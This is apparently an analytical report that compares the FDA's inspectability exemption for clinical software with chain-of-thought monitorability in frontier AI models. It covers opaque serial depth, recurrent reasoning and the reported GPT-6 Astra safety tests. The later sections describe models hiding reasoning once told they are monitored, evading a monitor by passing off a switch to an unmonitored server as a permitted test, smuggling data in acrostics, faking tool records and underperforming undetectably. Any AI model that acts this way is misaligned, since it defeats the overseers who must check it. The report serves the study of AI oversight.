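| 4 | Let her independently review the basis of the advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't disclose its inputs |

Only Criterion 4 concerns inspectability, so a completely readable program can still count as a device if it fails one of the others. The insulin calculator may do only simple arithmetic, but it is a device because patients use it. A five-line scorecard that warned nurses of sepsis would also be a device because the alarm calls for an urgent response.

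### What a doctor must be able to review

Criterion 4 could mean that a doctor must be able to follow the software's calculation, or only to check whether its advice is medically sound. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) favoured the second reading soon after the Act passed. According to the post, Congress surely didn't expect doctors to understand code and algorithms, only to see the clinical basis of a recommendation.

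The FDA's current non-binding guidance is close to that view. It recommends that developers tell doctors what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and what is known or missing about the individual patient. A developer can summarise its general approach as "AI/ML techniques", provided the summary has enough detail for the user.

One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It meets the first three criteria but still counts as a device because the doctor can't tell which facts from the patient's record it considered, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its advice. Better documentation would fix the first two problems. An additive model would fix the third, but Criterion 4 doesn't rule out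 an opaque network with a post-hoc explanation.

Another example is a program that ranks treatments for depression. It doesn't qualify for the exemption because the doctor can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which ones best match her patient. The developer could fix this by adding links and a few lines of text, without changing the model.

The exemption therefore rewards software whose advice a doctor can justify, whatever its architecture. A doctor who checks a recommended antibiotic against a guideline may catch a bad recommendation even if she doesn't know how the software arrived at it. But she won't learn whether the software has picked up a bad rule that will harm a later patient.

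Language models make this kind of checking harder. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that they fail Criterion 4 if regulators take it seriously. The reasons a model gives for its advice are also generated text and may not be its actual reasons. Its citations may be invented, or may be real papers that don't support the claim. Inaccurate accounts of the model's reasons matter less if the doctor only needs a sound medical justification, but bad citations matter either way, because a doctor who trusts a citation without opening the paper hasn't reviewed the evidence.

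### The rules of 2022 and 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance narrowed the exemption, excluding some software that would have qualified under the 2019 draft, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains. The new guidance classified software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation or supported time-critical decisions.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It still holds that a single, specific recommendation fails Criterion 3, but it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may now recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device.

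According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the revision also exempts some risk scores. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt. Software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours is a device, even if its model is just as readable.

The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis of the advice and will over-rely on it, a tendency known as automation bias. Cooley points out that the only evidence the FDA cites for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper. Gary Weissman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that nobody has clearly defined a time-critical emergency or what it takes to understand the basis of a recommendation. Developers therefore have to guess whether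 their software qualifies for the exemption.

### Whether developers reshaped their products

An exemption like this could lead developers to build more readable software, but it could also lead them to make other changes that keep them outside regulation.

The 2022 guidance encouraged the second response. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the guidance seemed to always require a list of options, even if only one was clinically appropriate. Suppose a program finds that one antibiotic suits a patient and two others would probably fail. Its developer could keep the exemption by listing all three. The doctor wouldn't understand the software any better, and she might choose one of the other two.

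It is harder to show that developers did this. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that its rules were arbitrary and would discourage innovation. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic found the new clarity helpful, but that some device makers that also welcomed it cautioned that products might take longer to reach the market. None of these reactions and predictions shows that a developer redesigned a product. Exempt software doesn't appear on the FDA's list of authorised devices, so researchers can't easily count it, let alone track how developers changed it.

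There is better evidence that hospitals rely on software the FDA hasn't reviewed. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* (2023), on AI in the care of older patients, notes that algorithms built into electronic health records have traditionally escaped FDA review, and that the line between recommending a decision and driving it blurs easily. The health-records company Epic supplied hospitals with a sepsis alarm that had no FDA clearance, a type of software that the 2022 guidance classes as a device. In an outside evaluation, the alarm missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

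A developer can also try to avoid regulation by saying that its product isn't for medical use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the company was probably trying to stay outside the legal definition of a device. They infer this from the wording, without direct evidence of OpenAI's motives. They add that the disclaimer shouldn't decide whether the product is a device, because the FDA can also consider a product's design and how customers use it.

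The Cures Act gives such a company no reason to make its chatbot inspectable, because advice for patients fails Criterion 3 no matter how well the chatbot explains it. A disclaimer is the company's only easy way to avoid device regulation.

### Device-like advice from unregulated models

Language models can give the kind of advice that would make them medical devices even when told not to. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was an unauthorised decision support tool and must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. Then they asked about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Every run also included a plea from a desperate intern who didn't know what to do, in case the emergency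 request hadn't produced a directive. They ran each of five clinical settings five times per model.

| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

Including 48 examples from the FDA's guidance in the instructions didn't lower the overall rates in emergencies. With the intern's plea, GPT-4's rate fell to 68 per cent but Llama-3's rose to 76.

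The study shows that a rule based on intended use fits general-purpose models badly, because a developer can intend a model for preventive advice and a doctor can still ask it about a cardiac arrest. It doesn't show that unregulated models harm patients. All the advice was clinically appropriate, and much of it, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, is what a bystander should do. The models date from 2024, and the researchers tested only one way of restraining them, written instructions.

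### What the public learns about reviewed devices

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption must go through device review, in which the FDA looks mainly at performance and doesn't require a readable model. By December 2025, 1,059 of the AI devices that had passed, or 78 per cent, were for radiology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Software that analyses scans fails Criterion 1, so the exemption gave most of these developers no reason to choose a readable design.

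Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), under which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the evidence for the existing product was weak, the evidence for the new one can be weak too. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. In 28 of those trials the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect indicator, and in only three was it something that matters to patients directly, such as survival. The researchers relied on links in FDA summaries and automated searches, so they may have missed some trials, but they would have to have missed a great many to alter the finding that few devices have them.

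The FDA's public summaries also leave out much of what a doctor would need to judge a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 of them. Nearly half didn't give the study design, more than half didn't give the size of the training sample, and 95.5 per cent gave no patient demographics. Six reported data from randomised trials. Participants at an FDA workshop described in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) said the public information might not be enough for informed decisions.

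The FDA sees more than it publishes, and a device's labelling may contain more than its public summary. Still, under the guidance, the developer of an exempt program should describe its data and validation so that a doctor can decide whether they fit her patients. Oddly, she may be unable to find the same facts in the public summary of a device that the FDA has reviewed, and has to trust the agency instead.

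Nobody has shown which arrangement is safer. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks from exempt software. But much of its evidence on decision support concerned simple tools, such as prompts to ask patients about smoking. The report has little evidence on complex models that give advice on diagnosis.

### The asthma rule

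The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a 1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it correctly ranked the first as higher risk 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

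But a program that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have taken away the treatment that made them look safe. The researchers decided against the neural network because it might have learned this rule or others like it, and nobody could check whether it had.

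Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model that allowed some pairs of factors to interact, using records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It ranked 85.8 per cent of pairs of patients correctly, slightly more than the 84.6 per cent for random forests, an opaque method. It learned the asthma rule too, but this time doctors could see the rule on a graph and remove it.

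An accuracy test would not have caught the problem. Suppose 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive care, 15 per cent would die without it, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for asthmatics will do well on any set of past records, because the asthmatics in those records also received intensive care. A trial that used the model to decide whom to send home would reveal the mistake, but only after some of those patients had died.

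The case has limits as evidence. No hospital had used the neural network, so inspection prevented only a possible harm. Doctors recognised the rule as wrong because they already knew asthma was dangerous, but they might have accepted an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test. Removing asthma from a model may not fix the problem if another factor, such as a patient's medication, carries the same information.

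### Whether people catch errors when they can look inside

Specialists found the asthma rule by studying a whole model before anyone used it. A doctor using decision support has to judge one recommendation about one patient, and experiments on that task have been much less encouraging.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested it in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did two cases without AI, then six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, for example one that diagnosed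 pneumonia much more readily in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

| | Accuracy without an explanation | Accuracy with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations recovered only about 2.3 of those points, a gain that was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss.

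These figures also give a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without explanations, the AI added 2.9 points on cases where it worked properly and subtracted 11.3 where it was biased, so it would help on average if fewer than about 20 per cent of cases were biased. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33 per cent. The difference between the thresholds could easily be due to chance, and with or without explanations, a hospital would do far better to find the bias beforehand.

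The FDA treats time pressure as an obstacle to independent review, but the biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy even though they were answering an online survey, with no patient waiting for treatment. One reason may be that a highlighted X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's output but not how they influenced it. About two-thirds of the participants also didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way, and training clinicians might improve that awareness.

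People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see its entire formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes a series of experiments with 3,800 online participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a simple linear model that used either two features or eight. Some of them could see the model's formula, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. After practicing on ten apartments, participants estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own.

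People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow the model's advice significantly more closely when it was good. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

This is surprising because anyone who can see the formula can work out that extra bathrooms have inflated a price. For example, a model that adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot would value a 700-square-foot apartment at $1.6 million with three bathrooms and $1 million with one. The researchers think the additional numbers overloaded people, who then paid less attention to the apartment itself. In a later experiment, they warned participants when an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula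 largely disappeared.

The participants were not property experts and had little at stake, so the result may not apply to a doctor treating her own patient. But it counts against the idea that only post-hoc explanations fail, because the model was a linear formula with two inputs, which is about as inspectable as a model can be.

Explanations work better if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the AI's explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people relied less on bad advice. Someone can follow a line through a maze and see at once that it crosses a wall. A doctor can't check an AI's answer that way from a highlighted patch of lung, but might be able to from a link to the right paragraph of a guideline.

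### The medical critics of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never depended on understanding why treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a careful test. London would therefore judge AI systems by their measured accuracy and reliability, and restrict each system to the tasks it has been validated for.

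This is a strong argument against requiring explanations *instead* of tests, but a weaker defence of current practice, because regulators hardly ever require clinical trials of AI devices, as they do of new drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium can rely on evidence about patient outcomes, while a hospital that buys an AI device usually has only evidence about its accuracy on past cases, the kind of test that the asthma rule would have passed. London's standard would require far more trials than companies now run.

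In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam examine what explanations tell a doctor about a particular patient. They argue that when an explanation shows which part of an image a model used but not why it reached its answer, people supply whatever reason seems sensible to them. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume the model responded to the shadow she sees there, when it actually responded to something irrelevant nearby. Instead of relying on such explanations, they recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients. The JAMA trial two years later fits their prediction fairly well.

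They still think explanations are useful when developers and auditors examine how a model behaves across many patients. The pneumonia case was this kind of inspection, so it doesn't contradict their view.

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues apply a similar argument to regulation in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argue that post-hoc explanations give users a false sense of understanding and do little for accountability, and that requiring them may exclude more accurate systems. They want agencies such as the FDA to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where appropriate.

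Rudin makes much the same criticism of post-hoc explanations but concludes that high-stakes decisions need readable models. For pneumonia, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy. But most AI devices analyze scans, and developers have few readable models that perform as well as opaque ones on that task, so the advice of Babic and colleagues is more practical there. Their criticism also applies to the Cures Act exemption. If a developer can satisfy Criterion 4 with a convincing explanation of an opaque model, the exemption replaces regulatory review with a check that doctors may be unable to perform.

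### From doctors to overseers of frontier models

A government could adapt this exemption to frontier AI. For example, a licensing authority could offer a faster review to developers whose models pass a monitorability standard. That would give developers a reason to reduce the inspectability cost without banning any design. But experience with medical devices suggests that they would also look for easier ways to qualify, such as rewriting the documentation or the statement of intended use. The authority would have to judge a model by what it can do and how people use it, because a disclaimer doesn't stop a general-purpose model from giving emergency medical advice and wouldn't stop one from helping with a cyberattack.

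The authority should also test whether the people who are supposed to review a model can do so. Criterion 4 mostly requires a developer to supply information, on the assumption that a doctor will use it. Jabbour and colleagues instead planted errors and measured how many clinicians still reached the right diagnosis. Developers already run a similar test when they measure uplift for AI monitors, and a regulator could require one for human reviewers. The experiments also suggest having specialists review a model before release, with warnings about unusual cases, instead of relying on each user to review it.

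London's alternative, testing outcomes, is harder to apply to frontier AI because there is no record of the worst harms to measure. A good record can also mislead, as the asthma rule shows. Asthmatic patients seemed to be at low risk because hospitals watched them so closely. An AI model might likewise cause few problems because its developer monitors it closely, and a company that looked only at the record could conclude that the monitoring was unnecessary.

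## What inspectability costs in frontier models

A frontier developer can offer inspectability in two ways. It can try to build a model whose internal workings people can read, which is currently far too expensive, or it can keep a model that has to write down its reasoning. The second option costs much less, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much.

### Readable internals

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from thousands of others and may play a small part in hundreds of unrelated tasks. Working out how the model closes a quotation mark therefore requires tracing an enormous number of weights, most of which have only a small effect.

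Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to stop this tangle from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models on computer code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training therefore had to find solutions that used only a few connections per neuron.

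The researchers next looked for the part of the model that handled a given simple task. They removed as many neurons as they could while the model still did the task well, and called what remained a circuit. One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. In that circuit, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another responds differently to single and double ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. The model could still do the task when the researchers deleted everything except these few parts, but failed when they deleted the parts themselves. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

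This is much closer to reading a scorecard than anything else researchers have done with a language model, but a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If an ordinary frontier training run costs $25 billion, as Scott Alexander assumed, a sparse equivalent would cost $2.5 trillion to $25 trillion. Part of the penalty comes from hardware, because AI chips multiply full grids of numbers quickly and gain little from scattered zeros. Better chips might reduce the penalty, but the reduction would have to be very large to make sparse frontier models practical.

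The sparse models were also tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues found that larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but they couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Frontier models have many thousands of times more. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could understand parts of the ordinary model by reading the sparse one. If that worked at scale, a developer might build a sparse copy of only the behaviour that worried it, such as deception, and leave its main model unchanged.

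Guide Labs, a start-up, accepted less readability in exchange for a much smaller loss of performance. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion weights and passes its internal numbers through a layer of concepts before it chooses each token. The company picked about 33,000 of the concepts in advance, the model learned about 100,000 more in training, and the remaining part of the layer has no labels. The layer adds up the concepts' contributions, so a user can see how much each one counted towards a token. Guide Labs says the model reaches about 90 per cent of the capability of comparable models, with less training data.

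That figure comes from the company selling the approach, and it can't be compared directly with the 100-fold penalty for sparse models, since the last tenth of a benchmark score may take far more than a tenth of the computation. The two models also let inspectors read different things. An inspector of Steerling can see that a concept such as "legal risk" pushed the model towards a word, but not the computation that activated the concept. In the sparse model, an inspector can follow the computation itself, but only for tasks about as hard as matching quotation marks. A rule requiring readable internals would therefore either ban frontier models or allow models in which only the last step is readable.

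### How a model reasons in loops

Written reasoning is the inspectability that frontier models already have, and its cost is whatever a developer would gain by letting the model do more of its thinking unwritten. The most developed way to do that is recurrent depth. Geiping and colleagues built the best-known early example, a model with 3.5 billion weights, for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It produces each token in four steps:

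1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into internal numbers.
2. A block of four layers combines those numbers with a second set, which starts out random, and produces a new version of the second set.
3. The same four layers run again on the new version. They receive the numbers from the text again each time, so the model doesn't lose track of the question.
4. After a chosen number of rounds, two closing layers turn the result into a token.

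During training, the number of rounds varied randomly around an average of 32, so the model learned to make progress with however many it got. With 32 rounds, the computation passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. More rounds improved its answers to reasoning problems up to a point, while easy questions needed only a few. The intermediate results were all lists of numbers, and nothing in the training encouraged them to resemble words.

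Running a layer again takes as much arithmetic as running a new one, so looping layers mainly saves memory. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its layers four times. It did about as well as ordinary models with 8 billion weights, and on some tests matched ones with 12 billion, while storing about a third to a fifth as many weights. But its four passes take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion weights, which is 30 per cent more than the 8-billion models need and 13 per cent less than the 12-billion ones.

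If the same held at the frontier, a developer that gave up loops would have to store several times as many weights but would do roughly the same amount of computation. The extra storage matters because memory on AI chips is scarce, but the penalty would be far smaller than for sparse models. It would also be well below the tenfold advantage that the median safety researcher guessed latent reasoning would eventually have over written reasoning, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the guess concerned models that replace most of their written reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues looped small models a few times. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says loops appeal commercially because they get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. That fits the published results, but when he asked OpenAI for details about its own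 loops, the company referred him to a short public statement.

### Counting the steps nobody can read

Regulators could use opaque serial depth to measure how far a design has gone in this direction. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. All of a model's calculations can be drawn as a diagram, with arrows from each result to the calculations that use it. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the diagram that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token.

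The earlier examples counted each layer as one step. That is too loose for a rule, since a developer could merge two layers and call them one. Redwood Research instead counts operations that combine two numbers into one. Much of a transformer's work consists of adding up long lists, and adding 8,192 numbers two at a time takes 13 rounds, because 2 multiplied by itself 13 times is 8,192. For an ordinary transformer, the total comes to roughly

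*layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17)*

where *w* is the model's width (how many numbers it keeps for each token), *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up.

For example, a model might have 60 layers and a width of 8,192, and process a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer counts for (4 × 13) + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole model for 60 × 86 = 5,160.

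| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, twice as wide | 5,400 |
| 120 layers | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, run 20 times per token | 103,200 |
| 60 layers, feeding internal numbers back for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

Doubling the width makes the model much larger but adds less than 5 per cent to its depth. Running the stack twice adds as much depth as doubling the number of layers. An ordinary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning still has a depth of 5,160, because an overseer can read what the model passes on at each token. The model in the last row does as much thinking without producing anything an overseer can read.

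According to Redwood, no reasoning model with public weights has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised to find a closed one above 34,000. The looped 60-layer model in the example would pass 34,000 on its seventh loop. A cap of 34,000 would therefore allow a few loops but rule out designs that reason at length in their internal numbers. It would probably be only a small burden on developers today.

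The measure still needs work before anyone writes it into law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, gets a high count because of long chains of trivial arithmetic, which Redwood regards as a flaw in the definition. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, also has an unusually high depth per layer, but Redwood thinks the concern is partly justified in that case. The count also doesn't measure whether the written text makes sense. Redwood accepted this so that companies could calculate depth before training a model.

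### What OpenAI has measured

Even with today's architecture, it can take extra computation to get the same ability from a model whose written reasoning is easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI called this extra computation the "monitorability tax" in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025).

To measure the tax, they first scored monitorability. They gave a second AI system a model's reasoning, actions or both, and asked whether the model had, for instance, relied on a planted hint. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases.

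Monitors scored higher when models reasoned for longer, so a developer can make a system easier to monitor by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons at length. The tax is the extra computation this takes. Suppose the large model uses 100 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, for a total of 200,000 units. The small one uses 40 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 320,000 units. If they solve equally many problems, the tax is 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real tax varies with the task and with how much extra monitorability the developer wants. Unlike the computation used for training, the extra computation recurs with every query, and it makes the customer wait longer.

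The developer then has to pay for the monitor. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now monitors all external use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. OpenAI also gives up some control over how its models reason. Pachocki writes that the company has tried never to reward or punish a model for the content of its chain of thought, because a model trained to have nice-looking thoughts may learn to hide the others. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly for this reason, but also to stop rivals from training on it. A company that didn't care about monitoring could correct rambling or embarrassing reasoning directly.

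Training may reduce what developers give up to make a model inspectable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when reading its reasoning helps someone predict its output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in all three models tested. Bakker and Anwar had deliberately made these models' reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing it or by training the model against a monitor. The results may not carry over to a frontier model that has become hard to monitor for unknown reasons, but the method would only add a training stage and leave the architecture unchanged.

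### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Amir Efrati reported in The Information that the company had used recurrent depth to improve the model. The article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, relied on an unnamed person who knew about Astra's development. Efrati wrote that the technique meant less of the model's thinking would be visible. This wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, according to Efrati, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers taking the technique further.

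Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He inferred from the article that the amount of hidden reasoning was limited, but he mainly feared that OpenAI would scale it up until the model reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. He drew on his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents faked records of the tools they used. He argued that with enough hidden reasoning, such agents could construct an elaborate false account of events, and investigators would find no trace of the planning.

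Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, responded at first with a string of expletives. He and his colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company adopts neuralese in March 2027 and can no longer tell what its models are thinking. His colleague Thomas Larsen said events now seemed to be ahead of the scenario.

About four hours after the story appeared, Jakub Pachocki answered that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. Larsen called this great news and said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but said the direction was still worrying and urged him to get the industry to adopt a monitorability standard with careful technical specifications.

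Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming possibility. One researcher, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra is hard to monitor*, had said she would become much more worried if Astra ran the equivalent of 100 passes before writing a token, and it clearly doesn't. But the figure shows little about how much OpenAI changed, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, would be more useful. If GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000 and Sol 6,000, Pachocki's statement would be true if Astra had a depth of 18,000, three times Sol's, and also if Astra were slightly shallower than Sol. Redwood notes that models with public weights have hardly become deeper in recent years, so even doubling the depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

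### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra before release and contributed results to the card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
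| Follows such an instruction (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning, when the model is told to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The instructions in the first two rows were harmless, such as writing the reasoning in alternating capital and lowercase letters. They matter because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out of it. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the right answer. Sol was given the same instruction but wrote its guess in its reasoning.

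The third row measures problems by how long they take a person. A model that can solve half-hour problems without writing anything down has much more room for unwritten planning than one limited to four-minute problems, though competition maths may be a poor measure of the ability to plan sabotage. UK AISI warned that the figure might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. It also ran out of time to test Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether the model would evade monitors in practice.

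Even when OpenAI didn't ask Astra to hide anything, the model was harder to monitor than Sol in most tests, mainly because it wrote less. Some of its chains of thought were empty. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that a developer could recover much of the lost monitorability by making the model think for longer. But in two sets of tests, the gap remained even when Astra reasoned at length. In one of them, a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave a plausible medical case without mentioning that opinion.

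Astra also changed its behaviour when told about the monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some attacks succeeded with no written reasoning.

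A monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still caught every attack on the decoy. It also caught nearly all attempts to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems, though Astra fooled it at least once by presenting a switch to an unmonitored server as a permitted test. Monitoring actions worked better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. When testers told both models to smuggle out confidential sales figures, Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code.

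The loss is greatest where a harmful act looks innocent from outside. An attack on a server leaves a trail of commands, but a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model gave it on purpose. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly underperformed in a test, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". Any outcome test has this weakness, because a regulator that measures dangerous abilities has to assume that the model is trying.

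OpenAI takes some comfort from a test in which Astra had to solve hard maths problems secretly while writing software. Astra couldn't solve them without written reasoning, and the full monitor detected that reasoning every time. The company infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so the danger may be largely limited to harmful tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. Mowshowitz replies that someone plotting a revolution can keep train times in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as he doesn't write down the plot. A model might likewise write out the innocent parts of a plan and leave only the incriminating step unwritten. His objection seems right, because every step of the maths problems would look out of place in a software project, and the monitor was looking for maths.

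OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model behaves better, even if it's harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That could mean Astra misbehaved less, or that less of its misbehaviour was detected. Astra also did better in OpenAI's behavioural tests that don't depend on reading the model's thoughts, though the company acknowledges that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what they prove. OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" but doesn't say what the limit is, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out.

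### How much the loops were to blame

How much Astra's design reduced inspectability depends on how much of the decline in monitorability came from its recurrent loops. If the loops caused most of the decline, OpenAI could recover much of the lost monitorability by removing them. If greater intelligence caused most of it, a developer would have to forgo that intelligence to recover the monitorability.

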